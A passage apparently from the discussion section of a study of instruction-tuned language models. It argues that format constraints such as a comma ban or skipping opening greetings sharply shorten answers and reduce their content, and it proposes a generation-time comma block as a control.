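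The behavioural results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that tuning teaches only style. If content and format were separate, a ban on commas would change the punctuation but not the facts. These models seem to have learned a way of answering in which the format helps determine how much they include. The opening words may play a part in this, since Qwen's answers shrank from 448 to 113 words when a prompt told it to skip greetings such as "Certainly!" and start with its first substantive sentence. This learning is narrow, because a small change in the request disrupts it, but it has a large effect on content.

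A more ordinary explanation for some of this is that the ban cues the models to write something short and plain. Blocking commas during generation, without mentioning the ban in the prompt, would test this. If the answers stayed long, the wording of the request would be responsible, but if they still collapsed, the models would depend on the commas themselves. Blocking commas would also ensure that base models obeyed the ban.

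Under either explanation, the two-pass results support the claim that the knowledge was available, because the models recovered most of the length once they had written a draft. The loss of half the facts counts against the claim that only style changed. The tuned models could write the longer answer, but whether they did depended on habits learned in tuning.
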